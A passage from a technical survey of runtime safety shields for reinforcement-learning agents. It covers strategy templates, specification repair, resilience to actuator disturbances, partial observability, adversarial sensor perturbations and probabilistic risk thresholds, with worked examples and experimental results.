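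Suppose the agent must visit state 7 of the seven-state graph again and again. The moves from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4 are unsafe, and the move from 1 to 7 forms a live group by itself. This example has no co-live moves. They would arise if, for example, a drone could use an old charging station for now but eventually had to stop using it.

This template describes every winning strategy for the recurring goal, because the only way into state 7 is from state 1. That doesn't contradict the theorem of Bernet and colleagues, since "again and again" is a condition on the whole infinite play, and no finite number of detours breaks it. For the same reason, a shield cannot use the template as a simple list of allowed moves.

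Computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than solving the game with the standard algorithm. The main advantage of templates is that a program can combine those for several goals without starting again. If a new goal is added while the system is running, the program computes a template for that goal and adds its conditions to the existing ones. If the conditions conflict, for example because a live group consists only of moves that another goal forbids, the program has to compute new templates.

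The method can miss a solution that exists, but in tests on 1,400 games with several goals, it always found the whole winning region. When the goals arrived one at a time, it was much faster than an existing solver that had to start again with each new goal.

### Raising the probability of a needed move

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) turns templates into a working shield, called a Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shield (STAR). The policy must assign a probability to each action, and the shield changes these probabilities based on what has happened so far.

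1. It sets the probability of every unsafe move to zero.
2. For each co-live move, it counts how often the agent has made the move and subtracts γ times this count from the move's probability.
3. For each live group, it counts how often the agent has passed up the group since last using it, and adds γ times this count to the probability of each move in the group.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1, removes every move whose share is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

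The enforcement parameter γ sets how strongly the shield intervenes, and an operator can change it while the system is running. For example, the operator could raise γ after an alarm, when the robot has to reach a safe zone quickly.

Suppose the policy in state 1 chooses 2 with probability 0.9 and 7 with probability 0.1, and let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After eight detours in a row, the shield has added 0.8 to the weight of 7, so both moves have weight 0.9 and the agent goes to 7 with probability 1/2. The probability of nine detours in a row is about 2% with the shield and 39% without it. After 170 detours in a row, the move to 2 has only 5% of the total weight, which is the threshold θ, so the shield forces the agent to go to 7. With γ = 1, this happens after 17 detours.

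The threshold therefore acts as a deadline that the agent rarely reaches, because the growing probabilities usually bring it to the target much earlier.

#### What the theorems guarantee

If the game graph is correct and play starts in the winning region, shielded runs satisfy the specification either in every case or with probability 1, depending on the template.

Anand and colleagues also prove that the shield can interfere as little as the designer likes over any fixed period. For histories of a given length that could still satisfy the specification, small enough values of γ and θ keep the loss in probability below any chosen limit. The theorem does not cover infinite runs, where the shield may have to intervene repeatedly.

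The reward can also stay close to the original policy's, but only if the agent can win from every state. If the reward is a long-run average, the agent must also be able to keep moving back and forth between the rewarding states and the goal.

#### Three tests

In the first test, a robot on a grid collects rewards in one region and has to keep visiting another. Anand and colleagues generated 383 grids and ran the robot for 100,000 steps on each. Higher values of γ led to more visits and lower rewards, especially when the two regions were far apart. The researchers also tried making the policy more random, which satisfies the goal with probability 1, but visits remained very infrequent.

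The second test used *Overcooked-AI*, a game in which two agents prepare soups together. The shield had to ensure that they kept producing soups that met additional recipe requirements. The safety and reachability analysis for the largest kitchen used a game with 2.2 million states. Computing its shield took about an hour and was done once, before the agents started.

The third test used a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield had to steer it to the pad, which was in a random position in each of 200 landings.

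| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

These are good results for such a crude model. The lander's real state has eight dimensions, including its speed and angle. The shield's game uses only the lander's position on a grid of 60 by 60 cells and assumes each action moves the lander by exactly one cell.

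Because that assumption is false, none of the theorems applies to the lander. Even the safety guarantee fails, since the safety-only shield was supposed to prevent any landing outside the pad, but 69% of its runs did not end on the pad. With STARs, 26 of the 200 runs (13%) did not end there. The 87% figure was also obtained with a well-chosen value of γ, which a designer would have to find by testing.

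### Repairing the specification at run time

If a lander doesn't move as the model predicts, it breaks an assumption the shield depends on. Georgescu and colleagues propose a shield that detects such violations and revises its GR(1) specification by changing the assumptions about the environment and, if necessary, the agent's guarantees.

When the environment breaks an assumption, the system pauses and takes up to four steps:

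1. A learning program weakens the assumption so that it allows what has just happened.
2. A solver checks whether the agent can still keep all its guarantees.
3. If it cannot, the solver produces a strategy with which the environment would break one of them, and the learning program uses this example to weaken the guarantees.
4. The solver computes a new shield.

In the earlier mine example, the repair starts when high water and methane occur together, and it drops the assumption that they never do. The two pump rules then conflict, so the repair weakens the less critical one, which is about water. The pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

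Georgescu and colleagues trained an agent in a mine where the assumption held and tested it in one where it didn't. With a fixed shield that enforced both rules whenever possible, the agent broke the weakened rules in every test episode. With the repaired shield, it never broke them, and its average reward was slightly lower (−765 instead of −747). A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also satisfied them, but its reward was −1,018 because it could not choose to pump when electricity was cheap.

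In a second experiment, with the submarine game *Seaquest*, oxygen ran out twice as fast as the model assumed. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the unrepaired shield, but the repaired shield always prevented this. The agent's reward, however, fell from about 225 in training to 59. The specification also required the submarine to keep reaching divers, but the reported success rates cover only the oxygen rule.

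These shields block any move after which the environment could make a goal unreachable. The agent can therefore always still reach its goals, but the shields don't force it to. To make sure that it does, a designer would have to add a deadline, a template or enough exploration.

#### Assumptions that no finite run can break

Georgescu and colleagues also considered the rule that high water must eventually go down. The agent cannot guarantee this, because the environment can keep methane in the mine forever, which forces the pump to stay off. They therefore added the assumption that there will always be another time when the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row.

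This restores the guarantee, but no monitor can prove the new assumption false, because even after a thousand steps of methane, the gas might clear at the next step. The system can only warn an engineer that the assumption looks doubtful. If the engineer instead assumes that the methane clears within 100 steps, a monitor can detect a violation once the 100 steps have passed and start a repair.

### When the environment can withhold the goal

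No shield can ensure that the agent reaches a goal if the environment can prevent it. In the water tank, a shield can keep the level between 1 and 99 litres forever. Suppose the agent also has to raise the level from 10 litres to 50. With the valve open, at least 1 litre flows in per second, but the environment can keep the inflow at 1 litre and let 1 litre flow out, so the level stays at 10. With the valve closed, the level cannot rise.

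The attractor computation shows in its first round that the agent cannot force the level to 50 litres from any lower level, because even at 49 litres no action is sure to raise it. Neither a deadline of a year nor exploration would change this. A shield that raised the probability of opening the valve to 100% would not help either, because the water could drain away as fast as it came in.

The engineer therefore has to change the tank or justify a stronger assumption. If a larger inlet pipe guarantees an inflow of at least 1.5 litres per second, the level rises by at least half a litre per second, and the agent can reach 50 litres within 80 seconds. The engineer could instead assume that, while the valve is open, the level will repeatedly rise by at least 1 litre in a single second, however long the agent waits. The agent then only has to leave the valve open until 40 such seconds have occurred.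 Because the assumption doesn't limit the time between them, the shield can guarantee that the level will reach 50 litres, but not by any deadline.

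## What if the environment interferes with the agent's actuators or sensors?

A shield can pick a safe move and still fail if a motor carries out a different one. It can also fail if its estimate of the current state is wrong because sensor readings are missing, late or falsified. Unlike the lasting damage discussed earlier, these faults do not remove any of the agent's moves.

### Moves that sometimes go wrong

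Actuators are the motors, valves and other devices that carry out an agent's actions. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor that ends at a cliff. The corridor's cells are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on by their distance from the cliff, and cell 0, over the edge, is the only unsafe state. On each turn the agent can stay or step one cell in either direction. Occasionally it slips and slides one cell towards the cliff instead of making its chosen move.

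If the model leaves out the slips, every cell from 1 upwards is equally safe, and the shield lets the agent walk along the edge. If the model treats each slip as an ordinary hostile move, the environment can make the agent slip on every turn until it falls, whichever cell it starts from, so no shield exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that, for sensors and actuators in general, ignoring faults is too optimistic and assuming constant failure is too pessimistic to be useful. It suggests giving each fault a probability, but an engineer may have no reliable figure for a rare fault.

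In 2016, Dallal, Neider and Tabuada added disturbance edges to the game graphs of safety games. These edges start in agent states and show where the play may go if the agent's move fails. They assume nothing about how often disturbances happen, and ask how many the agent can survive. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann extended the method to many other objectives in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017).

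A strategy is *k*-resilient from a state if it wins every play from there that has at most *k* − 1 disturbances. The resilience of a state is the largest *k* for which the agent has such a strategy. A state with resilience 0 is lost even without disturbances. From a state with resilience 1, the agent can guarantee a win as long as no disturbances occur.

In the corridor, cell *d* has resilience *d*. An agent that stays put in cell *d* has only reached cell 1 after *d* − 1 slips, so staying put is *d*-resilient. No strategy does better, because *d* slips in a row carry the agent over the edge whatever it does. Cells 1 and 50 are both in the winning region of the plain game, although it takes 50 slips to go over the edge from cell 50 and only one from cell 1.

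### Surviving any number of disturbances

Resilience can also be ω (omega), the first number after all the finite ones, or ω + 1.

- **ω:** the agent can win despite any finite number of disturbances, but not despite infinitely many.
- **ω + 1:** the agent can win even if infinitely many disturbances happen.

In an example from Neider and colleagues, a father repeatedly asks Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so her resilience is ω + 1. If she sends her older brother Bob, the father may get angry with her for not going herself. She can tolerate this any finite number of times, but not infinitely often, so her resilience is ω. If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may drop the jug, and even one broken jug is unacceptable, so her resilience is 1.

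*Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann, 2019) explains why the value ω cannot occur in a safety game on a finite graph. If infinitely many disturbances can make a strategy lose, the losing play still reaches an unsafe state after finitely many moves. Only finitely many disturbances have happened by then, so a finite number was enough to defeat the strategy.

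On an infinite graph, however, a state in a safety game can have resilience ω. Suppose the corridor has no far end and the agent may choose its starting cell. For any number of slips, it can choose a cell from which it survives that many, but it must choose before knowing how many will occur. The starting state then has resilience ω, although no single strategy achieves it. This can happen only if some state has infinitely many moves. Otherwise, some positional strategy always achieves the best resilience.

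### Computing the resilience of every state

For safety games, the algorithm extends the attractor construction.

1. Compute the environment's attractor to the unsafe states. These states have resilience 0.
2. Find every other agent state with a disturbance edge into the set computed so far. Add these states to the set, then add all states from which the environment can force a visit to the enlarged set. The new states have resilience 1.
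3. Repeat step 2, raising the value by one each time, until it adds nothing. The states that never joined have resilience ω + 1.

In the corridor, the first step finds only cell 0. The next round adds cell 1, because a slip there leads to cell 0. The round after that adds cell 2, and so on.

The seven-state graph from earlier shows why step 2 also needs an attractor. Without disturbances, the agent can stay safe from states 1, 2 and 7. Suppose the agent's move in state 2 can fail and take it to state 4, which is lost. State 2 then joins the set in the first round of step 2. State 7 joins next, because the environment can move from there to state 2. State 1 follows, because all its moves lead to 2, 3 or 7. All three states have resilience 1, although only state 2 has a disturbance edge.

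This takes little extra computation. The linear-time attractor algorithm can keep its counters from one round to the next, so it examines each move and each disturbance edge at most once. A single run finds the answer for every number of disturbances. Another method is to let the environment control the disturbances and record in the state how many it has left, as with the limit on gusts, but each run then covers only one limit, and a limit of ten makes the graph about eleven times as large.

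A shield can use these values to tolerate *k* − 1 disturbances. It starts in a state with resilience at least *k*, then allows a move only if every possible next state has resilience at least *k* minus the number of disturbances so far. A disturbance lowers the resilience by at most one, so after *k* − 1 of them the play is still in the winning region. With *k* = 3, the shield in the corridor keeps the agent from stepping below cell 3 until its first slip, and below cell 2 until its second. The shield can detect each slip by comparing the agent's new position with the one the agent chose.

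### When the agent has to take the risk

In a safety game, the agent can avoid risky states if it has an alternative, but an agent with a recurring goal may have to enter them. Suppose a drone must repeatedly return to its depot, and the only route passes a gusty tower where a single gust would wreck the drone. If the drone hovers at a distance, no gust can reach it, but it fails its task, so the hovering position has resilience 1, like the route past the tower.

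Neider and colleagues handle such games by alternating two updates. The first raises the value by one across a disturbance edge, as before. The second gives a state the value *k* if the environment can force the agent either to enter a state with value at most *k* or to fail its objective. Once the finite values stop changing, they separate ω from ω + 1 by solving one more game, in which the environment decides when disturbances happen and can cause any number of them.

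For a graph with *n* states, the method solves a number of ordinary games proportional to *n*, so it takes at most polynomially longer than solving the same game without disturbances. Parity games with disturbances can still be solved in quasipolynomial time, and positional strategies are still enough. By contrast, solving the games of Brihaye and colleagues, in which a saboteur moves failures around the graph, is EXPTIME-complete.

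Resilience is a coarse measure, however. From cell 3 of the corridor, staying put and walking away from the cliff are both 3-resilient, but if the slips are far apart, the agent that walks away will survive many more of them. Neider and colleagues point out a similar problem with lost states. In some of them, a disturbance could carry the agent back into the winning region, so it would be better to wait there than in a state without that chance. Both kinds of state have resilience 0, so the algorithm doesn't distinguish between them. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada had already addressed this kind of recovery for safety games, and it matters when choosing a shield's fallback action.

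### Disturbances in games with chance

*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) extends the idea to systems that also involve known probabilities. In its opening example, a drone can fly to its target close to some trees or keep its distance from them. Both routes work in calm air, but only the route farther from the trees still works if there is a gust.

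When chance is involved, the objective is to succeed with a probability above some threshold. A strategy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that can push this probability to the threshold or below. Grover and colleagues prefer this definition because a largest tolerable number may not exist. For example, a strategy might withstand every average below 2.5 disturbances per play but fail at 2.5.

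The worst-case breaking point is the smallest *k* such that the environment can break the strategy using at most *k* disturbances in any play, ignoring plays with probability zero. The expected breaking point is the smallest average number of disturbances per play that lets the environment break the strategy. In one of the paper's examples, the worst-case breaking point is 2 and the expected one is 1.1.

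The following game has the same two values. The agent must reach its goal with probability above 0.4, and it always reaches it without disturbances. A disturbance in the first state makes the agent fail half the time and otherwise takes it to a second state. From there, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9, or 0.4 if another disturbance occurs there.

- If the environment disturbs only the first state, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is still enough.
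- If it always disturbs both, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The worst-case breaking point is therefore 2.
- If it always disturbs the first state but the second with probability only 0.2, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.4, which is no longer enough. The average number of disturbances is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1.

Grover and colleagues recommend the expected value where disturbances are frequent. However, the expected value can hide rare plays in which a few disturbances cause all the damage, so the worst-case value is more informative for a guarantee.

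#### How often instead of how many

Some strategies can be broken only by infinitely many disturbances. Suppose an agent walks towards a target one cell per turn, and each disturbance throws it back four cells. If the disturbances stop, the agent reaches the target. To keep it away forever, the environment has to throw it back once every five turns, a frequency of 20%. If each disturbance threw it back nine cells, 10% would be enough. Comparing these frequencies shows which of two such strategies is harder to break, which the number of disturbances can't show because it is infinite for both.

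For safety, the long-run frequency of disturbances needed to make a strategy fail does not help compare strategies that can fail. A crash is final, so the environment needs no disturbances after it, and the frequency is 0 for all of these strategies. The frequency is undefined for a strategy that disturbances cannot make fail.

Computing the expected breaking point of a given positional strategy takes polynomial time, and computing the worst-case one takes polynomial space. In an ordinary finite game, finite resilience is always smaller than the number of states, but in a game with chance, a finite breaking point can be larger. A strategy with the best worst-case breaking point may need to remember how many disturbances the environment has left, which a positional strategy cannot do.

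### When several states look the same

All these methods assume that the agent and the shield have access to the current state. If two states produce the same sensor reading, the shield has to track every state the system could be in and may allow an action only if it is safe in all of them.

Suppose a robot moves between a left room *L* and a right room *R*, and it must move on every turn. Going right from *L* leads to *R*, and going left from *R* leads to *L*, but going left from *L* or right from *R* leads into a pit, the third state *P*. The robot's sensor gives the same reading in both rooms.

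To solve this game, one builds a new game whose states are sets of possible states. Three states have seven non-empty subsets, and the four that contain *P* are unsafe. The other three are:

| Where the robot could be | After "left" | After "right" | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*L*} | {*P*} | {*R*} | right |
| {*R*} | {*L*} | {*P*} | left |
| {*L*, *R*} | {*L*, *P*} | {*R*, *P*} | none |

If the robot knows where it starts, it can stay safe forever by alternating actions. It needs memory to do this, because the correct action changes but the sensor reading doesn't. If it doesn't know where it starts, no action is guaranteed to be safe, although it could stay safe from either room if it could see which room it was in.

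#### A safe action can lead to a dead end

An ordinary shield computed for an agent that sees everything can fail when the agent can't tell which state it is in, even if we allow only the actions that the shield permits in all the possible states. Suppose the floor of the left room is slippery, so that a robot going right from *L* may stay in *L*. This is harmless for a robot that sees, because both rooms are safe, so "right" is allowed in {*L*}. After that move, however, the possible states are *L* and *R*, and no action is safe in both. Solving the game on sets, which accounts for later moves, shows that {*L*} is lost and then that {*R*} is lost too, so an absolute shield on this floor needs a better sensor.

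#### Neither player may have a winning strategy

As in the earlier game of secret picks, hidden information can leave both players without a winning strategy. If the floor isn't slippery and the environment secretly places the robot in one of the two rooms, the agent has no strategy that is safe in both. The environment has no winning strategy either, because whichever room it chooses, some alternating strategy keeps the robot safe forever.

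The game on sets is still determined because it lets the environment wait for the agent's move before deciding which room the robot was in. Raju and colleagues similarly let the saboteur decide late whether a suspect node was deleted. A lost set therefore means the agent has no guarantee of safety, but the environment may be unable to force a crash. If both rooms are equally likely, the robot survives a guess half the time, and if it survives, it knows where it is.

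#### The number of sets

A game with *n* states has 2^*n* − 1 non-empty sets of possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for the drone's grid of 100 cells. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable in general, because the sabotage game in which the traveller sees only nearby nodes is EXPTIME-complete and so can't be solved by any polynomial-time algorithm.

Accurate sensors reduce the number of possible sets. If the drone's position reading is off by at most one cell in each direction, the drone is in one of at most nine cells. Each reading then allows at most 511 sets, or at most 51,100 for all 100 readings. Updating the current set while the system runs takes little computation, since the shield only has to follow one set at a time. Most of the computation goes into finding out beforehand which sets are lost.

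### Shields for imperfect perception

The usual model for an agent that can't fully observe the state is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that computing policies for POMDPs is hard and can be undecidable. A shield can avoid part of this difficulty by allowing only some of the safe actions. An absolute shield also depends only on which states are possible, not on the probabilities, so the finite game on sets of states is enough.

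The computation can still be too large. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore models the safety requirements in parts instead of computing one shield for all of them. Its agents stayed safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle, and also received higher rewards.

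When a neural network estimates the state from camera images, it could in principle mistake any state for any other. If the shield allows for every such error, its set of possible states soon contains every state, and it blocks every action. Researchers have therefore started to use the fact that some errors are much rarer than others.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the perception system output a set of states instead of a single guess. A statistical method called conformal prediction makes this set large enough to contain the true state with a probability the designer chooses. The shield allows an action only if it is allowed in every state of the set. The paper's case study is a system that guides airplanes along taxiways using camera images.

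The probability applies to each reading separately, so the risk that at least one set misses the true state grows over a long run. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also notes that the statistical guarantee assumes the agent visits states that resemble those in the data, and a different control policy can lead it to other states.

#### Checking every compatible belief

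Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate how often the perception system makes each error in each state. These rates don't depend on where the agent goes. They estimate each rate as an interval because the data are limited. The shield tracks the agent's belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything observed so far. Because the error rates are intervals, a range of beliefs fits the same observations. The shield allows an action only if, under every belief in that range, an ordinary shield that could see the true state would allow it with at least a chosen probability β.

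Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either room and gets a new sensor that confuses them between 5% and 20% of the time. If the sensor reports "left room", the probability that the robot is there lies between 80% and 95%. Going right is safe only in the left room. A shield with β = 0.75 allows the move, but one with β = 0.85 blocks it because the probability could be as low as 80%.

The error rates may also change from step to step within their intervals, so the shield guards against the worst rate at every step. When confidence in the intervals is high, every action the shield allows meets a stated minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps.

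Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on four simulated tasks, including a taxiing aircraft and a cart that balances a pole. Their method and its variants made the system safer than the best earlier shields. Tracking a range of beliefs helped most where a shield that assumes exact error rates was too optimistic and one that tracks only which states are possible was too cautious. The version that covers all compatible beliefs is too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling can handle them, but without the same guarantee.

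### Readings that arrive late

A delayed sensor gives an exact but old state. The agent knows where it was a few steps ago and which actions it has chosen since, so its current state must be one that those actions could have led to. The set of such states usually grows with the delay.

In the water tank, delayed readings force the shield to act earlier. The level must not exceed 99 litres, and it rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. With current readings, the shield had to close an open valve at 98 litres if the valve was free to switch. If each reading is one second old, the shield has to close the valve at a reading of 96 litres. The level may already be 98 by then if the valve has been open since the reading. The shield also has to open a closed valve at a reading of 2 litres instead of 1, because another litre may have flowed out.

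The delay does not change the limit for opening the valve. The shield may open a closed valve at up to 93 litres, and the level cannot rise while the valve is closed, so an old reading of 93 litres means that the level is no higher now. The effect of a delay depends on what can happen during it, which a fixed safety margin would not account for.

In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops shields that solve safety games with delayed observations. For cases where a post-shield can substitute any of several safe actions, the thesis also compares choosing the action that maximises "controllability" with choosing the one that maximises "robustness". Cano Córdoba tested the shields on a grid and in CARLA, a driving simulator.

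### Readings that an attacker has changed

An attacker who can alter an agent's sensor readings can make a bad action look like the best one without changing the environment. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, study an attacker who knows the true state and can change each reading by up to a limit that the agent knows.

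The defence, which Sun and Zheng introduced in earlier work, again tracks the set of possible states. It starts with all states and updates the set in two stages:

1. **Filter:** keep only the states from which the attacker could have produced the current reading.
2. **Propagate:** after the agent's action, replace these states by all the states that the action could lead to from them.

If the limit is correct, the true state always stays in the set. Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells and the attacker can shift its reading by one cell. A first reading of 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. The robot moves one cell to the right, so it must now be in 5, 6 or 7. If the next reading is again 5, only 5 and 6 remain. If the robot then moves right once more and the reading is 8, it must be in cell 7, so the attacker's inconsistent readings have revealed its exact position.

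For each action, the agent then finds the lowest value that its learned estimates give for any state in the set, and it chooses the action for which this value is highest. This rule handles uncertainty about the state as a shield does, but without a shield's safety guarantee, because the estimates can be wrong.

#### Does the protection come from training or from the rule?

The original method uses the worst case to learn the values in training and to choose actions afterwards. Choosing actions this way takes a lot of computation because the agent has to update and search the set at every step. If training alone made the agent robust, it could skip this search once deployed.

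Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained one agent with worst-case values and another with ordinary values, both under attack, then tested each with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary rule, which treats the reading as correct. They used a small grid with 500 random seeds, a continuous version of the same grid, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

In all three tasks, most of the protection came from applying the worst-case rule at run time. Training with worst-case values helped less on the small grid and had no measurable benefit on the continuous task. An agent trained under attack with ordinary values and tested with the ordinary rule did about as well as one trained without an attacker. At least for this type of learning, protection against false readings therefore requires a component that does extra work at run time, as a shield does.

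Even when nobody was attacking, the rule made the agent too cautious on the small grid because the set of possible states rarely shrank to a single one. In the row of cells, for example, if the readings are accurate and the robot moves from 5 to 6 to 7, the sets are {4, 5, 6}, {5, 6, 7} and {6, 7, 8}. Each reading fits all three cells, so the set never shrinks, and an attacker can keep the agent uncertain by leaving the readings accurate.

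The protection also depends on the attacker staying within the limit. If the set of possible states becomes empty, the agent has proof that the model or the readings are wrong. But an attacker can exceed the limit without emptying the set. If every reading is two cells too high, a robot that moves from 5 to 6 to 7 receives the readings 7, 8 and 9. Its sets are {6, 7, 8}, {7, 8, 9} and {8, 9, 10}, which are consistent with one another but never contain the robot's true position.

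## What if the environment's probabilities are unknown or change?

In the corridor beside the cliff, no absolute shield exists if the agent can slip on every turn. But if the agent slips with probability 10% on each turn, it can keep the danger small by walking away from the edge. A probabilistic shield uses such probabilities to limit the risk of a violation. They usually come from measurements, which may be inaccurate or out of date.

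### The smallest risk within *h* steps

Let *r*ₕ(*s*) be the smallest probability with which the agent reaches an unsafe state within *h* steps from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe, and *r*₀(*s*) is 0 if *s* is safe. In every other case, the program first computes the risk of each action *a*,

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *r*ₕ₋₁(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all next states *s*′. The smallest of these risks is *r*ₕ(*s*), because the agent can choose the safest action now and at every later step. The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. Computing all the risks takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and *h*.

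In the corridor, where each slip carries the agent one cell towards the cliff, a slip probability of 10% gives these smallest risks:

| Cell | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Suppose the agent is in cell 2, with *h* = 3 and ε = 0.05. Walking away from the cliff has a risk of 0.01, staying put has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, and walking towards the cliff has a risk of 0.1. The shield blocks only the last of these.

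If the agent then slips into cell 1, its safest action has a risk of 0.109, so no action meets the limit. Unlike an absolute shield, a probabilistic shield therefore needs a fallback even when its model is right. The fallback could be to allow only the safest action.

The horizon *h* has to be finite in most applications, because even a small risk at every step makes an accident practically certain over an unlimited run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the mission time or the expected battery life as the horizon.

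If the horizon is too short, the shield can miss dangers beyond it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an agent choosing between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but carries a risk of slipping at each step. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took the risky road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no unsafe runs. In another task, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

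Computing every risk in advance can be impractical in a large environment. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute risks at run time, and only for situations the agent could soon be in. Their shield does this while the agent travels to its next decision point, so it suits agents that don't have to decide at every step. In most of their experiments with a two-player version of the game *Snake*, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents that had never had one. This was true even when the shield penalised blocked actions during training.

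### The drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests several risk thresholds in a wind experiment with a 5% chance of displacement and a horizon of 20 steps. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 still flew between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent. They learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0, which took the long way round. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

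The shield with a threshold of 0 would be the same for any positive probability of a gust, because it forbids the same moves as a 20-step game. The other two shields depend on the 5% figure. If the real wind displaced the drone 10% of the time, they could allow actions with risks well above their thresholds.

### Risks add up

The threshold in this experiment applies to each decision separately. Suppose an action causes a crash with probability 0.06, every other action is safe, and the limit is 0.1. Using the risky action once is within the limit, but using it twice gives a total risk of 1 − 0.94² = 0.116, which is over it. A step-by-step shield still allows the action every time, because the risk from that point on is only 0.06 if the agent acts safely afterwards. After four uses, the total risk is 0.22.

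*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses three ways to handle a repeated risk:

- allow the action whenever the agent could still meet the limit from its current state;
- allow it only if the agent hasn't already used up the allowance;
- never allow it.

The article chooses the first and acknowledges that the shielded agent may then exceed the overall limit. It argues that the second kind of shield restricts an agent because of dangers it has already survived, and is often hard to compute. Never allowing the action works in this example, but in general it can leave the agent with no permitted actions. The right choice depends on what the limit is for. If a regulator allows one crash in a thousand flights, the risk of the whole flight matters, and the step-by-step shield doesn't control it.

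#### Why counting risks is difficult

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of a safety violation, there are tasks in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with any safe agent. When the limit is 0, the ordinary shield does both.

The proof uses a very small example, restated here for the drone. A gust carries the drone into one of two courtyards, each with probability 1/2. Each courtyard has a safe exit and an exit that always ends in a crash, and the limit on crash risk is 0.5. An agent that would take the bad exit in only one courtyard, either the left or the right, has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable. An agent that would take it in both is certain to crash.

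When the drone chooses the bad exit in the left courtyard, the shield can't determine what the drone would have done in the right courtyard. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with an acceptable agent. If it always allows the bad exit in both courtyards, the third agent crashes every time.

The paper offers two compromises. An optimistic shield calculates as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the current run didn't go. It adds up the extra risks along the run, each weighted by the probability of getting that far. In the example with the 0.06 action, the first use adds 0.06 and the second adds 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056, so the shield blocks the second. But it allows the bad exit in both courtyards, because each contributes only 0.5. A pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It always stays within the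 limit, but it blocks the bad exit in both courtyards, and in the paper's experiments it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield.

A third method builds up a list of permitted choices. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. Whenever the agent proposes another action, the program checks whether the most dangerous behaviour the enlarged list would permit still meets the limit. If so, it adds the choice to the list, and the shield allows it from the next run. Adding it during the current run would break the guarantee, because the shield could then accept the bad exit in whichever courtyard the drone reached.

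In a simulated delivery task with a 20% limit on risk, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 24% without a shield. A shield that allowed only the safest actions let through 21% of the agent's choices. A shield built from earlier runs let through 66%, and the risk reached the 20% limit. With a 1% limit, this second shield let through only 22%.

Shields that compare each action only with the safest alternative did much worse at staying within the risk limit. In a power-management task, one of them never intervened, and the agent's risk was 48% despite a limit of 1%.

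### When the probabilities come from data

All these calculations use exact probabilities. Suppose an engineer flies a drone past a building 20 times without a crash and estimates the risk as zero. If the true risk is 5% per flight, the chance of no crash in 20 flights is still 36%. A shield based on the estimate would then allow a move that should count as risky.

A more careful model is the interval MDP, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each next state after each action. A robust MDP is more general because its set of allowed probability distributions for each state and action need not be defined by bounds on individual probabilities.

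A robust MDP is again a game. The agent picks an action, the environment picks a distribution from the allowed set, and chance then draws the next state from that distribution. The smallest risk that the agent can guarantee is

*r*ₕ(*s*) = min over *a* of max over *μ* of Σ *μ*(*s*′) · *r*ₕ₋₁(*s*′),

where *μ* ranges over the distributions allowed for *s* and *a*. Solving stochastic games can be hard in general, but with a fixed number of steps and interval bounds, a program can simply work backwards from the last step.

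Suppose the engineer knows only that the probability of a slip in the corridor is between 5% and 20%. The worst case is always 20%, since slips only hurt the agent. In cell 2 with three steps to go, the worst-case risk is 0.04 if the agent walks away now and 0.072 if it stays put. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield has to block staying put, which it allowed when the slip probability was exactly 10%.

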